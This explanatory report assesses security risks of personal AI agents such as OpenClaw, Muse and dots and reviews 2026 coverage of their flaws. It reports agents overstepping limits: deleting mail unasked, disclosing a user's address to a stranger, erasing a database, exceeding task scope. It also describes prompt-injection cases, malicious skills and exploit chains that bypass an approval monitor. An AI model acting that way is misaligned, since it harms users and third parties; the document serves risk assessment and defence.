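# Proportionate security risk assessment for personal AI agents

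## What a personal AI agent is and how it can cause loss

A personal AI agent is software built on a language model that acts for one person through that person's accounts, files and devices. Unlike a chatbot, it "doesn't just answer questions, it actually does the work" (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026), such as opening a mailbox, filling in a form and sending a reply. To do this, it needs access that most people would hesitate to give a human assistant, and its failures can cause serious losses because it has that access.

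OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, is self-hosted, meaning that users install and maintain it on their own computer or a rented server. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that it gained more than 250,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub within four months, and that many of its users have no technical background. Meta's Muse came out in the United States on 8 September 2026 and runs in Meta's cloud. OpenAI's dots followed on 29 September and run in OpenAI's cloud, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). The advertised uses include everyday tasks such as scheduling, travel and budgeting, as well as writing code, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

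### One request, step by step

Suppose someone types "sort my inbox and pay the electricity bill". *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of OpenClaw that would handle this request. A gateway receives the message from WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat service and attaches it to a running session. A runtime assembles the text for the language model: the request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and stored notes from earlier sessions. The model produces a next step, such as listing the unread mail. The runtime carries out that step, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final report instead of another step.

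The agent has to read the user's mail to sort it, so the text the model processes soon includes messages from the bank, a sister, a shop and several people the user has never met. The agent then reads the electricity bill, perhaps as an attachment, and the electricity company's payment page. The user's instruction was eight words long, and other people wrote nearly everything else the model processes for this task.

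The agent also keeps records, so the user will have less to explain when next month's bill arrives. OpenClaw saves session transcripts on the user's disk, and its developers warn in their security guide that any program or person with access to those files can read them. Jin and colleagues also stress that a mistake or a planted instruction that gets into memory can influence tasks days later, even after the message that carried it is gone.

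The agent needs credentials (passwords, or tokens that stand in for them) to get into the mailbox and the electricity account. OpenClaw keeps many of these in files on the machine where it runs. Meta keeps them in separate storage, so that Muse can use a password without seeing it, and offers a one-time card number for purchases (Meta, 2026). Separate storage makes the password much harder to steal, but the agent can still pay the wrong company once it has logged in.

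What the agent may send or spend depends on the product and its settings. Muse users choose whether it can only read their email or also send it, and Muse asks them to confirm before it sends an email or buys something. Such a request is called an approval prompt. In May 2026, OpenClaw's default for a single trusted user was to run commands on the host computer without an approval prompt, which its developers said was deliberate. A later version of OpenClaw's guide, *Security*, calls the defaults conservative, partly because most chat channels reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't pass the message to the agent. This keeps strangers from giving the agent orders over chat, but the agent still opens their emails when its user asks it to sort the inbox.

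### Why planted instructions can work

A language model processes one long sequence of tokens, the fragments into which software splits text. The user's request, the sister's email and the shop's newsletter all go into that sequence. Developers add markers to show where the user's words end and a retrieved document begins, and they train the model to give the document less authority. But the model learns this from examples, as a tendency, and no mechanism inside it stops a sentence in an email from steering the next step as a user's request would. Developers cannot simply block emails from affecting the next step, because the agent needs information from them, such as the amount due.

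Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects only data. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, but language models offer no equivalent separation.

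Willison gives an example that could happen during the errand above. An email addressed to the user's assistant claims that the user wants all password-reset messages forwarded to an outside address and then deleted. The agent reads it along with the newsletter and the electricity bill. In June 2025 Willison thought there was a "very good chance" that a model would obey an instruction planted in a web page. That estimate is now dated, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model behind dots resists such attacks far more often than its predecessor did. But this resistance comes from training, which doesn't guarantee that the model will resist wording nobody has tried yet.

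A prompt injection can cause much more loss through some agents than others, and Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick way to spot the riskier ones. An agent has the trifecta when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Full access to an ordinary email account alone supplies all three. Willison points out that a request to a website, or even loading an image, can also carry stolen information to whoever runs the server.

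The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an agent can cause other losses. An agent with an inbox and a payment card could pay a fraudster without disclosing anything private, because untrusted content and the power to spend are enough. OpenAI's testers treated this as a separate danger. In their tests of dots, malicious emails tried to trigger diverted payments as well as forwarded mail and disclosures.

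### Three routes to loss

An agent can cause loss by acting on misleading content, which includes more than prompt injection. A forged electricity bill with the wrong account number contains no hidden instruction, but it can fool people too, and the agent may or may not do better than a tired person at spotting it. The new threat is content written only for the agent, in places where a person would never look. Filters that search for suspicious words are weak protection, as Zheng and colleagues explain, because an attacker can describe a transfer of money in endless ways without using any word on the list.

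Loss can also come from ordinary flaws, malicious add-ons and bad settings in the software around the model. The model's judgement hardly matters in these cases. Versions of OpenClaw from before 29 January 2026 had a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker take control of the agent after its owner clicked a single crafted link. The journalist Brian Krebs, whose March 2026 investigation Zheng and colleagues cite, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels whose settings left them open to the public internet, where anyone could take the owners' keys and tokens.

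Add-ons are harder to judge. OpenClaw users extend their agents with skills, which are files of instructions or code that teach an agent a task and are often written by a third party. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 skill submissions to ClawHub, the project's public marketplace, which compared three scanning tools. Of the skills flagged as malicious, over 80% were flagged by only one tool, not always the same one, and 0.69% were flagged by all three. A clean result from one scanner is therefore weak reassurance, although some of the lone flags may be false alarms. Skills also overlap with misleading content as a route to loss, because a harmful skill can consist entirely of plain English that the agent reads and follows.

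The remaining route to loss involves no attacker. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who asks OpenClaw to organize and archive old email. The agent classifies many messages as expired and deletes them without asking, and the user finds out afterwards. The paper gives no name or date for the case, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens. The mechanism is plausible, though, because "organize" is ambiguous, as is "sort my inbox". In the electricity bill example, the agent could pay last quarter's bill or pay the current one twice. Its own usage could also be expensive, since many OpenClaw users pay their model provider by the token. Zheng and colleagues mention a simple query that cost several hundred dollars because the model kept fetching the same full file. Long-running agents may be especially prone to errors of this kind. In OpenAI's tests, dots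 overstepped the limits of a task, usually in minor ways, about twice as often after ten intervening tasks as after five.

We distinguish these routes because they call for different remedies. An update repairs a software flaw. Better training makes a model harder to mislead and may also help it make fewer mistakes, but it won't close an exposed control panel. Backups restore deleted mail whatever caused the deletion, but they can't retrieve mail already sent to a stranger. Restricting access helps in all three cases.

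An agent's list of published vulnerabilities gives much more information about software flaws than about misleading content or deleted mail. OpenClaw's developers, for example, usually close a report of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past one of the product's own barriers, such as its login or its sandbox (a sealed-off area where commands can do limited damage). Their reasoning is coherent: models are known to follow bad text, and the barriers are what the project promises to maintain.

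### Likelihood, impact and what remains

Security assessors define risk as a combination of the likelihood of a loss and its impact. A skill that sometimes files receipts in the wrong folder is likely to fail, but the risk is low because the error hardly matters. Someone emptying a savings account through an agent would cause a serious loss, so the risk depends on how often that happens. For misleading content, likelihood depends on how often a real attack arrives and how often it works when it does. A laboratory test can measure only how often an attack works.

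An agent's potential impact can be described by its blast radius, which is everything it could expose, change or spend if an attacker fully misled it. For the inbox errand, this includes the mail, the balance available on the card and, less obviously, every other account that sends its password resets to that mailbox. Users can reduce the blast radius without knowing anything about attacks. For instance, Zheng and colleagues advise running OpenClaw under a standard user account, so that a compromised agent can reach that account's files but cannot alter the operating system. The blast radius is the largest possible loss, and most failures would cause much less, so a person who treats it as the expected loss will refuse nearly every use of an agent.

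Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen protections are in place. Suppose a user gives the agent a card with a $200 limit and requires approval for each payment. These protections prevent the loss of the user's savings through the card, but the user could still approve a forged $140 bill without reading it, and the risks to the user's mail remain. Some residual risk remains in any set-up where the agent is still useful. OpenClaw's developers tell their users that no "perfectly secure" arrangement exists, and OpenAI launched dots while still working on known weaknesses.

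A proportionate assessment matches precautions to the likelihood and size of the loss and to the value of what the user gives up by taking them. People tend to forget the last factor. For example, a rule that the agent must never read mail from unknown senders would block many attacks, but it would also stop the agent from reading the first bill from a new electricity supplier. The user would have to sort all mail from unknown senders by hand, which is the mail that most needs sorting.

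### Why "is it safe?" has no single answer

Two people can install the same version of OpenClaw, type the same eight words, and face very different losses. One is a retired teacher who runs it on a spare laptop. She connects a card with a $200 limit and a mailbox that receives only bills and newsletters. If everything goes wrong, she loses $200 and spends a morning on the phone. The other is a solicitor who runs it on an office computer with half a dozen skills by authors he has never heard of. He connects the firm's bank account and a work mailbox full of clients' papers. One wrongly forwarded message could breach a client's confidence, which a refund would not repair. If he removed the skills, disconnected both accounts, and asked only for a summary of tomorrow's public court listings, his risk would probably drop below the teacher's.

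The software was the same throughout, but the access, the task and the user varied. No one can say whether an agent is safe without knowing all three. Jin and colleagues similarly tie the severity of OpenClaw's risks to how it is deployed: whether one person or several use it, whether outsiders can reach it, whether third-party skills are running, and whether it has access to sensitive accounts. OpenClaw's developers ask users to be deliberate about who can talk to the agent, where it may act and what it can touch.

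People who agree on all of this still take roughly four positions on how worried to be. The most cautious would keep agents out of personal accounts altogether for now, because a single failure could do harm that outweighs the convenience. Sceptics think the danger is exaggerated, because demonstrating that an attack can work does not prove that ordinary users will encounter one. Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to use agents but never to let one agent hold the whole trifecta. Meta and OpenAI, which sell agents, maintain that several layers of protection together reduce the risk to a level that ordinary users can reasonably accept.

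## How public debate moved between alarm and dismissal in 2026

Public debate about the safety of personal agents peaked twice in 2026, first over OpenClaw between January and April, then over Muse between September and November. Researchers found real flaws both times, but many of the accounts that reached ordinary users left out the details needed to judge those flaws, and some of the reassuring accounts were no more careful.

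### OpenClaw and Moltbook, January to April

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project and has acknowledged that security was not his first concern. The agent went viral in late January, while he was renaming it from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw after a complaint from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* (Asghar, 2026) attributes much of the agent's success to ease of use. Programmers could already connect a language model to their own files and accounts, but most people lacked the time or skill. OpenClaw let them do it from a dashboard and then give orders over WhatsApp or Slack, and some users had it trade on their behalf.

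The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht then opened Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where only agents were supposed to post. Within days people were sharing screenshots of agents that had apparently founded a religion. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent", a reference to stories in which machines start improving faster than people can follow. Many readers took Moltbook for the first sign of a machine society.

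That reading lasted about a week, until the security firm Wiz reported in early February that outsiders could read and alter Moltbook's database, which held about 1.5 million login tokens for agents and about 35,000 email addresses. The records linked the agents to roughly 17,000 human owners, and the site had no way to check that a poster was an agent. Schlicht's team fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

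Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) then tested how much of the famous material came from agents acting alone. OpenClaw agents wake up on a regular cycle, so an agent posts at a steady rhythm unless a person prompts it. Li used this difference to examine six viral episodes. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing pointed to human involvement, and none began with an agent clearly acting on its own.

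The staged posts made agents look less alarming and the open database made them look more alarming, but only the database was relevant to whether to give an agent access to one's inbox. Even that was an ordinary mistake by the website's builders, and it would have exposed users whatever kind of software was posting there. Because both stories broke in the same fortnight under the name Moltbook, a reader who remembered only that Moltbook had been partly a hoax could easily discount the security warnings too.

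Warnings were arriving by 12 February, when Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, asked two specialists what ordinary users should do. Ben Seri, co-founder of the security company Zafran, compared using OpenClaw to working with a highly explosive material in a chemistry lab. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thought the average user might want to stay away, but he was glad that hobbyists had tried it first, because companies could learn from what went wrong. Security professionals were evidently divided. In a survey of 1,200 of them by the software company Ivanti, also included in Goldman's newsletter, 77% reported at least some comfort with letting autonomous AI act without human oversight.

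Pushback against the warnings came almost as fast. In the same month that Microsoft advised against running OpenClaw on an ordinary workstation, OpenAI hired Steinberger, who was publicly disputing some of the criticism. The hire must have looked like a vote of confidence to casual observers, though a company can want a developer's ideas without endorsing the security of his software.

By mid-April Asghar was calling OpenClaw a "security nightmare", as Goldman had, while insisting that the opportunity in AI was more than marketing hype. Nearly all the dangers he listed, including prompt injection and malicious skills, were possibilities. He described the unencrypted storage of credentials as less speculative, which was reasonable because anyone could check it by looking at the disk. Neither he nor Goldman named a person who had lost anything. Sceptics could fairly point that out, but two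 general articles are poor evidence that there were no victims.

### Muse, September to November

Meta seemed to have the OpenClaw episode in mind when it launched Muse on 8 September. SecurityWeek reported that the company was stressing safety and privacy, in particular that each user's agent would have its own virtual machine (a walled-off computer simulated on Meta's servers). Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system called Sentinel, which decides whether to allow an action Muse proposes, block it or ask the user. Meta's engineers wrote that they had "designed the system to assume the agent may be under attack".

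On 17 September Meta released a Mac version that could, with permission, reach local files, messages, notes and the calendar. Four days later the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a way to hijack it. By then people had downloaded Muse more than 2.5 million times, according to Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*. (A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known before the maker has a fix.)

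Another flaw became public on 27 September. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws privately. According to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), the flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. Meta strengthened its warnings to users around the same time.

OpenAI announced dots on 29 September, less than a day after the news that it had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, but TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) mentioned both the launch and the shelved model in its headline, which could suggest that dots run on the shelved one. The safety concerns were still relevant to anyone considering an agent. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the shelved model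 had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized actions.

TechSpot also devotes one sentence to an incident involving a real user and no attacker, in which Muse gave someone's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger over. Meanwhile, Meta employees had objected to an experiment in which human contractors handled calls for Muse, and Meta withdrew it. Their complaint was about privacy, but it is easy to confuse with the reports of software flaws circulating in the same weeks.

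Some of the later news was about old problems. On 5 October the technology site 404 Media broke the story of a flaw that could have let a Muse user escape the virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases at Meta (Koebler, 2026, *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*). The flaw mainly put Meta's own data at risk, and the company had hurried to fix it just before the public could use Muse, but the report added to the product's troubles four weeks after launch. Later that month it emerged that the web addresses of shared Muse chats revealed what the chats were about.

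The most technically serious finding came last, on 20 November, when the security firm NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could extract a user's conversations and stored memories from Muse. Coverage continued until at least 24 November, which is why some accounts give that date.

### What the headlines lost

Wardle, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, runs the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that makes free security tools for Macs. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting* (2026) reports his claim that a malicious program already running under the owner's account could change a hidden setting in Muse's Mac app to divert dictated requests to the attacker. According to Wardle, the attacker could add instructions that Muse would trust, or capture the token that signs in to the owner's Muse account and use it to direct Muse on other devices. Wardle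 used this to make Muse report the location of his own iPhone. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them. He said explicitly that he had not broken into Meta's cloud or defeated the part of macOS that protects saved passwords.

David Singleton of Meta replied that the flaw was local and could not be exploited remotely. Meta removed the setting within a day. Singleton's description was correct, but it doesn't settle how serious the flaw was. macOS normally restricts a program's access to the microphone and to other programs' files, which limits what ordinary malware can reach, whereas someone who controls Muse can do everything the owner has allowed Muse to do. Wardle also pointed out that a remote attacker could gain the local access the attack needs by persuading the owner to paste in one command.

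Mashable's headline on 22 September was that the flaw "lets attackers take over your Mac". This is backwards, because an attacker must already be on the Mac to use the flaw to take over Muse. The news site ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse reportedly has zero-day vulnerability* (2026) reposted the headline above an AI-generated summary, which added that the flaw allowed "remote code execution" and included speculation that malformed prompts might be the way in. Neither detail comes from Wardle. Anyone who relied on that summary would have worried about the wrong things and would not have learned the useful precautions, which were to be wary of unfamiliar commands and install the update.

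TechRadar's coverage also missed the fix. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*, wrote that Meta had yet to issue a patch, while other outlets reported the patch that same day. Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026) stated the precondition correctly in its subheading, but its headline called Wardle a "Meta Security Expert", wrongly suggesting that a Meta employee had rejected the product.

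There was room for the omitted details. In *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users*, Gonzales (2026) used a headline one word shorter than Mashable's to tell readers that malware was doing the hijacking, and his summary added that the malware was local and that Meta had patched the flaw. Some of the alarm came from Wardle himself, who said that it was "trivial to turn Muse into the ultimate backdoor". The iTnews headline, *Security researcher says don't install Meta's Muse AI assistant*, fairly reported his advice.

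NebuSec's finding drew a similar response. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, explains that the firm combined three weaknesses. The first was in the browser that Muse uses to turn web pages into PDFs. The second was in Sentinel, which misclassified some outgoing requests and so let private data leave without an approval prompt. The third was in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and gave the researchers control of the whole virtual machine, including the stored credentials and Sentinel itself. They did not reach other users' machines. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) adds that this was a laboratory demonstration and that, according to NebuSec, Muse's team had fixed everything before publication. Meta had not confirmed this.

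Four days later Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, described the attack in the present tense, whereas The Hacker News had used the past tense and attributed the hijacking to researchers. The difference matters because a user who thinks the vulnerability is still open has a reason to disconnect an email account tonight, while one who knows about the fix mostly does not. On the Russian site SecurityLab, the headline of the report by Antipov (2026) begins *ИИ больше нельзя верить* ("AI can no longer be trusted"), then accurately says that a web page made Muse rewrite its memories. The opening sentence, however, generalizes from three software flaws in one product to all AI, and the attack relied on a kind of browser bug that long predates language models.

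Some reassuring coverage also went beyond the evidence. Cornelißen attributes to NebuSec the statement that no real users were affected. The Hacker News more carefully reports that NebuSec did not say in its write-up whether anyone's data was accessed before the fixes went in. Cornelißen's summary also states without qualification that Meta has closed the gaps, although he explains later in the article that only NebuSec has said so. The evidence supported saying only that nobody outside Meta knew of any harm, not that none had occurred.

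### Amplification and attenuation

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn and colleagues tried to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public concern while more serious ones get little attention. They proposed that news of a hazard passes through "stations", such as scientists, reporters, agencies and groups of friends, which select and interpret it and so strengthen or weaken it. How much they do so depends on how much information there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatically they present it and what it comes to symbolize. The public response can then affect sales or regulation, for instance, and these effects can far exceed the original damage. The usual example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, which killed no one at the time but helped to set back nuclear power for decades.

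Wardle's disclosure fits the first half of this account well. At least a dozen outlets had covered it by the end of the next day, and successive versions left out preconditions. The story also spread quickly beyond the technical press. *Muse, Meta's Privileged AI Assistant, Has a Serious 0-day* (lamplighter, 2026), a post on the political forum Drudge Retort, reproduced the opening of an Ars Technica article on 22 September. It had one comment when it was archived, so wide coverage may not have meant wide concern. There is much less evidence for the second half of the account. Meta did change its warnings, but the download figure dates from the day of the disclosure, so it cannot show whether anyone was put off.

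Critics of the framework have long objected that "amplification" implies a true signal that society then distorts. The objection applies here because no one has a reliable figure for how often personal agents harm their users, so no one can say whether the overall level of alarm was too high or too low. Individual claims are easier to check. Mashable's headline, for example, was wrong about whether an attacker must already be on the Mac.

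Commercial incentives probably shaped some of the debate. *Meta's Muse AI assistant has a zero-day* (Arntz, 2026), which warned that "a simple terminal command can hijack Muse", appeared on the blog of Malwarebytes, which sells security software for Macs. *Security Bite* (Waichulis, 2026), a column that covered the affair, is sponsored by Mosyle, which sells software to make Apple devices safe for companies. SecurityLab's article ran beside an advertisement for a security firm's webinar on AI agents. NebuSec and Zafran also gain from attention. Meta was marketing Muse as safe, and the distinction between local and remote attacks, though true, served its interests.

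These interests are documented, but any effect they had on what people wrote is conjecture, and some of the evidence is against it. Wardle, whose foundation is a non-profit, used the most alarming language, while Gonzales, writing for a trade site full of security products, wrote the most careful summary. Wardle's decision to go public before telling Meta guaranteed a day of headlines about an unpatched flaw. He did it because he wanted users to understand the risk, and he thinks full disclosure is often the fastest way to get a flaw fixed.

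Exaggeration may also lead to dismissal. Someone who reads that Muse lets strangers take over a Mac, and learns the next day that the stranger would already need access to it, has some reason to discount the next warning. There is evidence for this effect in tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false warnings. Whether the same happens with personal agents is still a guess, since nobody seems to have asked users if Moltbook or the Muse headlines changed how they took later advice. Li studied who wrote the posts on Moltbook, not how the public reacted to them.

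### Normalization of deviance

Dismissal can also grow without help from the press. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in 1986. After several earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely and the engineers concluded that the damage was tolerable. The standard for acceptable damage loosened a little with every success, so nobody felt that they were breaking a rule. The seals then failed during a launch on an unusually cold morning.

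The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in late 2025. He worried that organizations trust a model's output because nothing has gone wrong yet, and gradually remove the checks on it. In January 2026 Willison predicted that coding agents were due a Challenger disaster of their own. Users of personal agents have many opportunities to relax their checks in the same way. Someone who reads every draft in the first week and finds nothing wrong may skim in the second and turn off the approval prompts in the third.

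A month without trouble is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose an agent has completed 300 errands with no visible failure and, for simplicity, that each errand has the same independent chance of one. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on that chance, at 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by 300, or 1%. At ten errands a day, that could still mean a failure about every ten days. The estimate also covers only failures the user would notice, and a user may not notice that someone has copied an email, because the original stays in place. Attackers may also take more interest in agents as more people use them, which would make last month's record a poor guide to next year's risk.

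It is harder to show that this happened in 2026. OpenClaw kept gaining users as the warnings accumulated, which could mean that people were growing used to the risk, that they had decided the benefits were worth it, or that they had never heard of it. OpenClaw's default of running commands without an approval prompt looks like a lowered standard, although its developers chose it deliberately. OpenAI, by contrast, kept to a standard when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though lowering it would have been easier. A survey that followed the same users over several months and recorded when and why they loosened their settings would be a much better test than these examples.

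## The case for keeping agents away from personal accounts

Abstention is the most cautious of the four positions. It requires one decision and no continuing vigilance, because a user who never connects an agent to an email account cannot later weaken their security by turning off approval prompts. Its best-known advocates are security professionals, some of whom admit they would like an agent themselves.

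### Who advises it

In a post on 19 February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers told readers to treat OpenClaw as untrusted code with lasting credentials, "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". They advised against using it with main work or personal accounts. They said anyone with a good reason to try it should use a separate or virtual machine, create accounts and data just for the agent, check its stored instructions for unexpected changes, and expect to wipe everything and start again. They thought the right decision for most organizations might be not to deploy it at all. Microsoft sells its own assistants, and the post pairs nearly every precaution with a Microsoft product, but readers can keep OpenClaw away from important accounts without buying anything.

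Gartner, which advises large companies on technology, had already taken a harder line on AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which have a built-in agent. In December 2025 its analysts wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists their reasons, including prompt injection and agents booking the wrong flights. They also worried that employees would have the browser complete their compulsory security training.

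Gartner called OpenClaw's risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). CSO Online's *What CISOs need to know about the OpenClaw security nightmare* (2026) reports that Gartner told companies to block downloads of OpenClaw, replace any corporate credentials it had used and prohibit unvetted skills. Gartner said companies could still allow it on isolated machines with throwaway credentials.

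The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, tells them to keep agents off any device or network that handles highly sensitive information. Martin Shelton assessed Muse for the foundation in *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way* (30 September 2026). He objected that Muse needs wide permissions, that Meta trains its models on users' interactions by default, and that the agent had surprised people. Muse gave one man's address to a stranger after he asked it to sell a keyboard. By his account, it also agreed to a bad price and never told him the buyer was coming, so the buyer drove half an hour and left with nothing.

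In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said in October that he "would love to get that kind of help" with email and bills. But he does not trust Muse or dots with his accounts, because he thinks large technology firms rushed such products out without enough security. He gives consumers the milder advice to be discreet about what they share.

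### The argument

These advisers mostly offer warnings and precautions, but their reasons fit together into an argument with five premises.

Prompt injection comes from the way language models read, so developers cannot remove it with an update as they could an ordinary bug. Ross McKerchar, the chief information security officer of the security company Sophos, thinks it is unclear whether the problem can be solved (McKerchar, in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*). The Freedom of the Press Foundation expects no solution soon, "if ever". Microsoft's researchers conclude that users should assume an agent that browses the web and installs extensions will eventually process something malicious. These views do not establish how likely a particular user is to suffer a successful attack, and the foundation acknowledges that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have made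 successful attacks less likely.

The case also assumes that an agent needs dangerous access to be useful, which is true of some tasks but not all. An agent that sorts an inbox and answers mail needs the whole lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. But according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*, OpenClaw agents often accumulate permissions far beyond what any single task requires. If so, many users could remove much of that access with little loss of function.

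Some losses are permanent, especially leaks. Gartner's analysts called the loss of company data to an AI provider's servers "irreversible and untraceable", a phrase that Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) quotes while attacking their conclusion. Agents also work fast. While OpenClaw was deleting her inbox, Meta's director of AI safety could not stop it from her phone (Krebs on Security, 2026). Grush (2026), in *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, cites a coding agent that erased a company's database and its backups in nine seconds.

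Users cannot judge whether the agents and skills they install are safe. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated this when he built a skill that could have stolen its users' credentials, then inflated its download count to over 4,000, making it the most popular on ClawHub. Developers in seven countries installed and ran it, CSO Online reports. Non-specialists are even less able to judge the risk. TextCortex, which promotes agents for companies, quotes an OpenClaw maintainer as warning that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't run a command line, the text window where programmers type instructions. Yet Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud soon offered to install it with one click. The foundation advises lower-risk users to choose an agent that follows industry best practices, but most of them have no way to check whether an agent does.

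The argument for abstention is that if nobody can rule out an attack, and some of the losses would be permanent, users need to know how likely those losses are before they connect an account. They can't find out, so they should wait. But people routinely accept small risks of permanent loss, including by using email, which thieves can also break into. The argument is therefore strongest for accounts whose exposure would be ruinous, such as a solicitor's mailbox full of clients' papers, and weak for a mailbox that receives only newsletters.

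### People who never agreed

The remaining premise concerns other people whose information is in the user's mailbox. A user can accept a risk to her own bank balance, but her inbox also contains a friend's account of a miscarriage and her brother's new address, and neither the friend nor the brother agreed to let an agent read these messages.

Muse makes this a large-scale problem. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that Meta's services have about 3.9 billion users, that Muse's memory may include information about their friends, family and contacts, and that non-users have no way to opt out. Shelton cites a technology columnist's report that Muse read his Messages app without explicit permission. Presumably, about half of those messages came from other people.

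Correspondents have long tolerated third parties reading their messages. Anyone who writes to a Gmail address already hands the message to Google, and the recipient could always forward it or show it to a secretary. A defender of agents could cite this to answer the complaint that a third party has read the message, but it is less convincing as a defence of what an agent does afterwards. A mail provider stores a friend's messages, whereas an agent may condense them into notes about her, combine those with her posts and photographs, and use them months later in an errand for someone else. An attacker who reached the notes would not have to search the mailbox for the same information.

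This objection doesn't depend on how much risk the user will accept, because she can't consent for her friends, and a $200 card limit doesn't protect them. But it may not require her to give up the agent. *בלעדי* (דוברוביצקי, 2026), published on the news site ynet in July, made public a document in which Israel's privacy regulator addressed the danger of agents in email accounts. The regulator was concerned about personal correspondence, shopping habits and medical conditions, which are often other people's as well as the user's, and it recommended strict cuts to agents' permissions. A user could give an agent a folder of bills and keep it out of her personal mail, which would protect most of her friends.

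### Never, not yet, not here, not for some people

Hardly anyone says that people should never use a personal agent. Gartner's analysts come closest, as they thought risk-averse organizations might have to block AI browsers for the longer term because agents will keep making mistakes even if attacks become rare.

Advice to wait is far more common. Gartner titled its report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance told CSO Online that the answer to OpenClaw in companies had to be "no" "at this point in time", and that he looked forward to trying it himself over the weekend. An earlier CBS News report includes advice against letting agents shop "yet". Such advice needs to specify when it would no longer apply. Gartner's condition, that companies can adequately manage the risks, is too vague for anyone to know when they have met it. By May 2026,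 Gartner's Chinese-language webinar *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026) was explaining how to use OpenClaw safely. It cited employees' growing demand for the software, which is a reason to relax a ban but not evidence that the software has become safer.

Some advice covers only the device. In March, for example, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff not to install OpenClaw on office machines. Running an agent on a separate computer protects the files on its owner's main one, but the agent can still forward everything in the owner's main inbox if it has access to that account. Microsoft's advice addresses this by also requiring separate accounts. Device rules matter even less for Muse, which does most of its work in Meta's cloud.

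The foundation's advice depends on who the user is. A journalist with confidential sources may face an attacker willing to write dozens of messages for that one inbox, and a source whose name leaks could lose a job or worse. The foundation says lower-risk users can use agents if they connect no account whose abuse could seriously harm their reputation. This advice seems the best supported of the four versions, because it ties the precaution to both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do. Its weakness is that people don't always know they are targets. For example, a reporter's husband may consider himself an ordinary user even though his calendar shows where she will be.

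### Is a safe set-up worth having?

McKerchar argues most directly that safety and usefulness conflict. He considers OpenClaw an interesting research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. He writes that even companies with deep experience in AI and security would probably struggle to reduce the risk effectively "while still retaining any productivity value".

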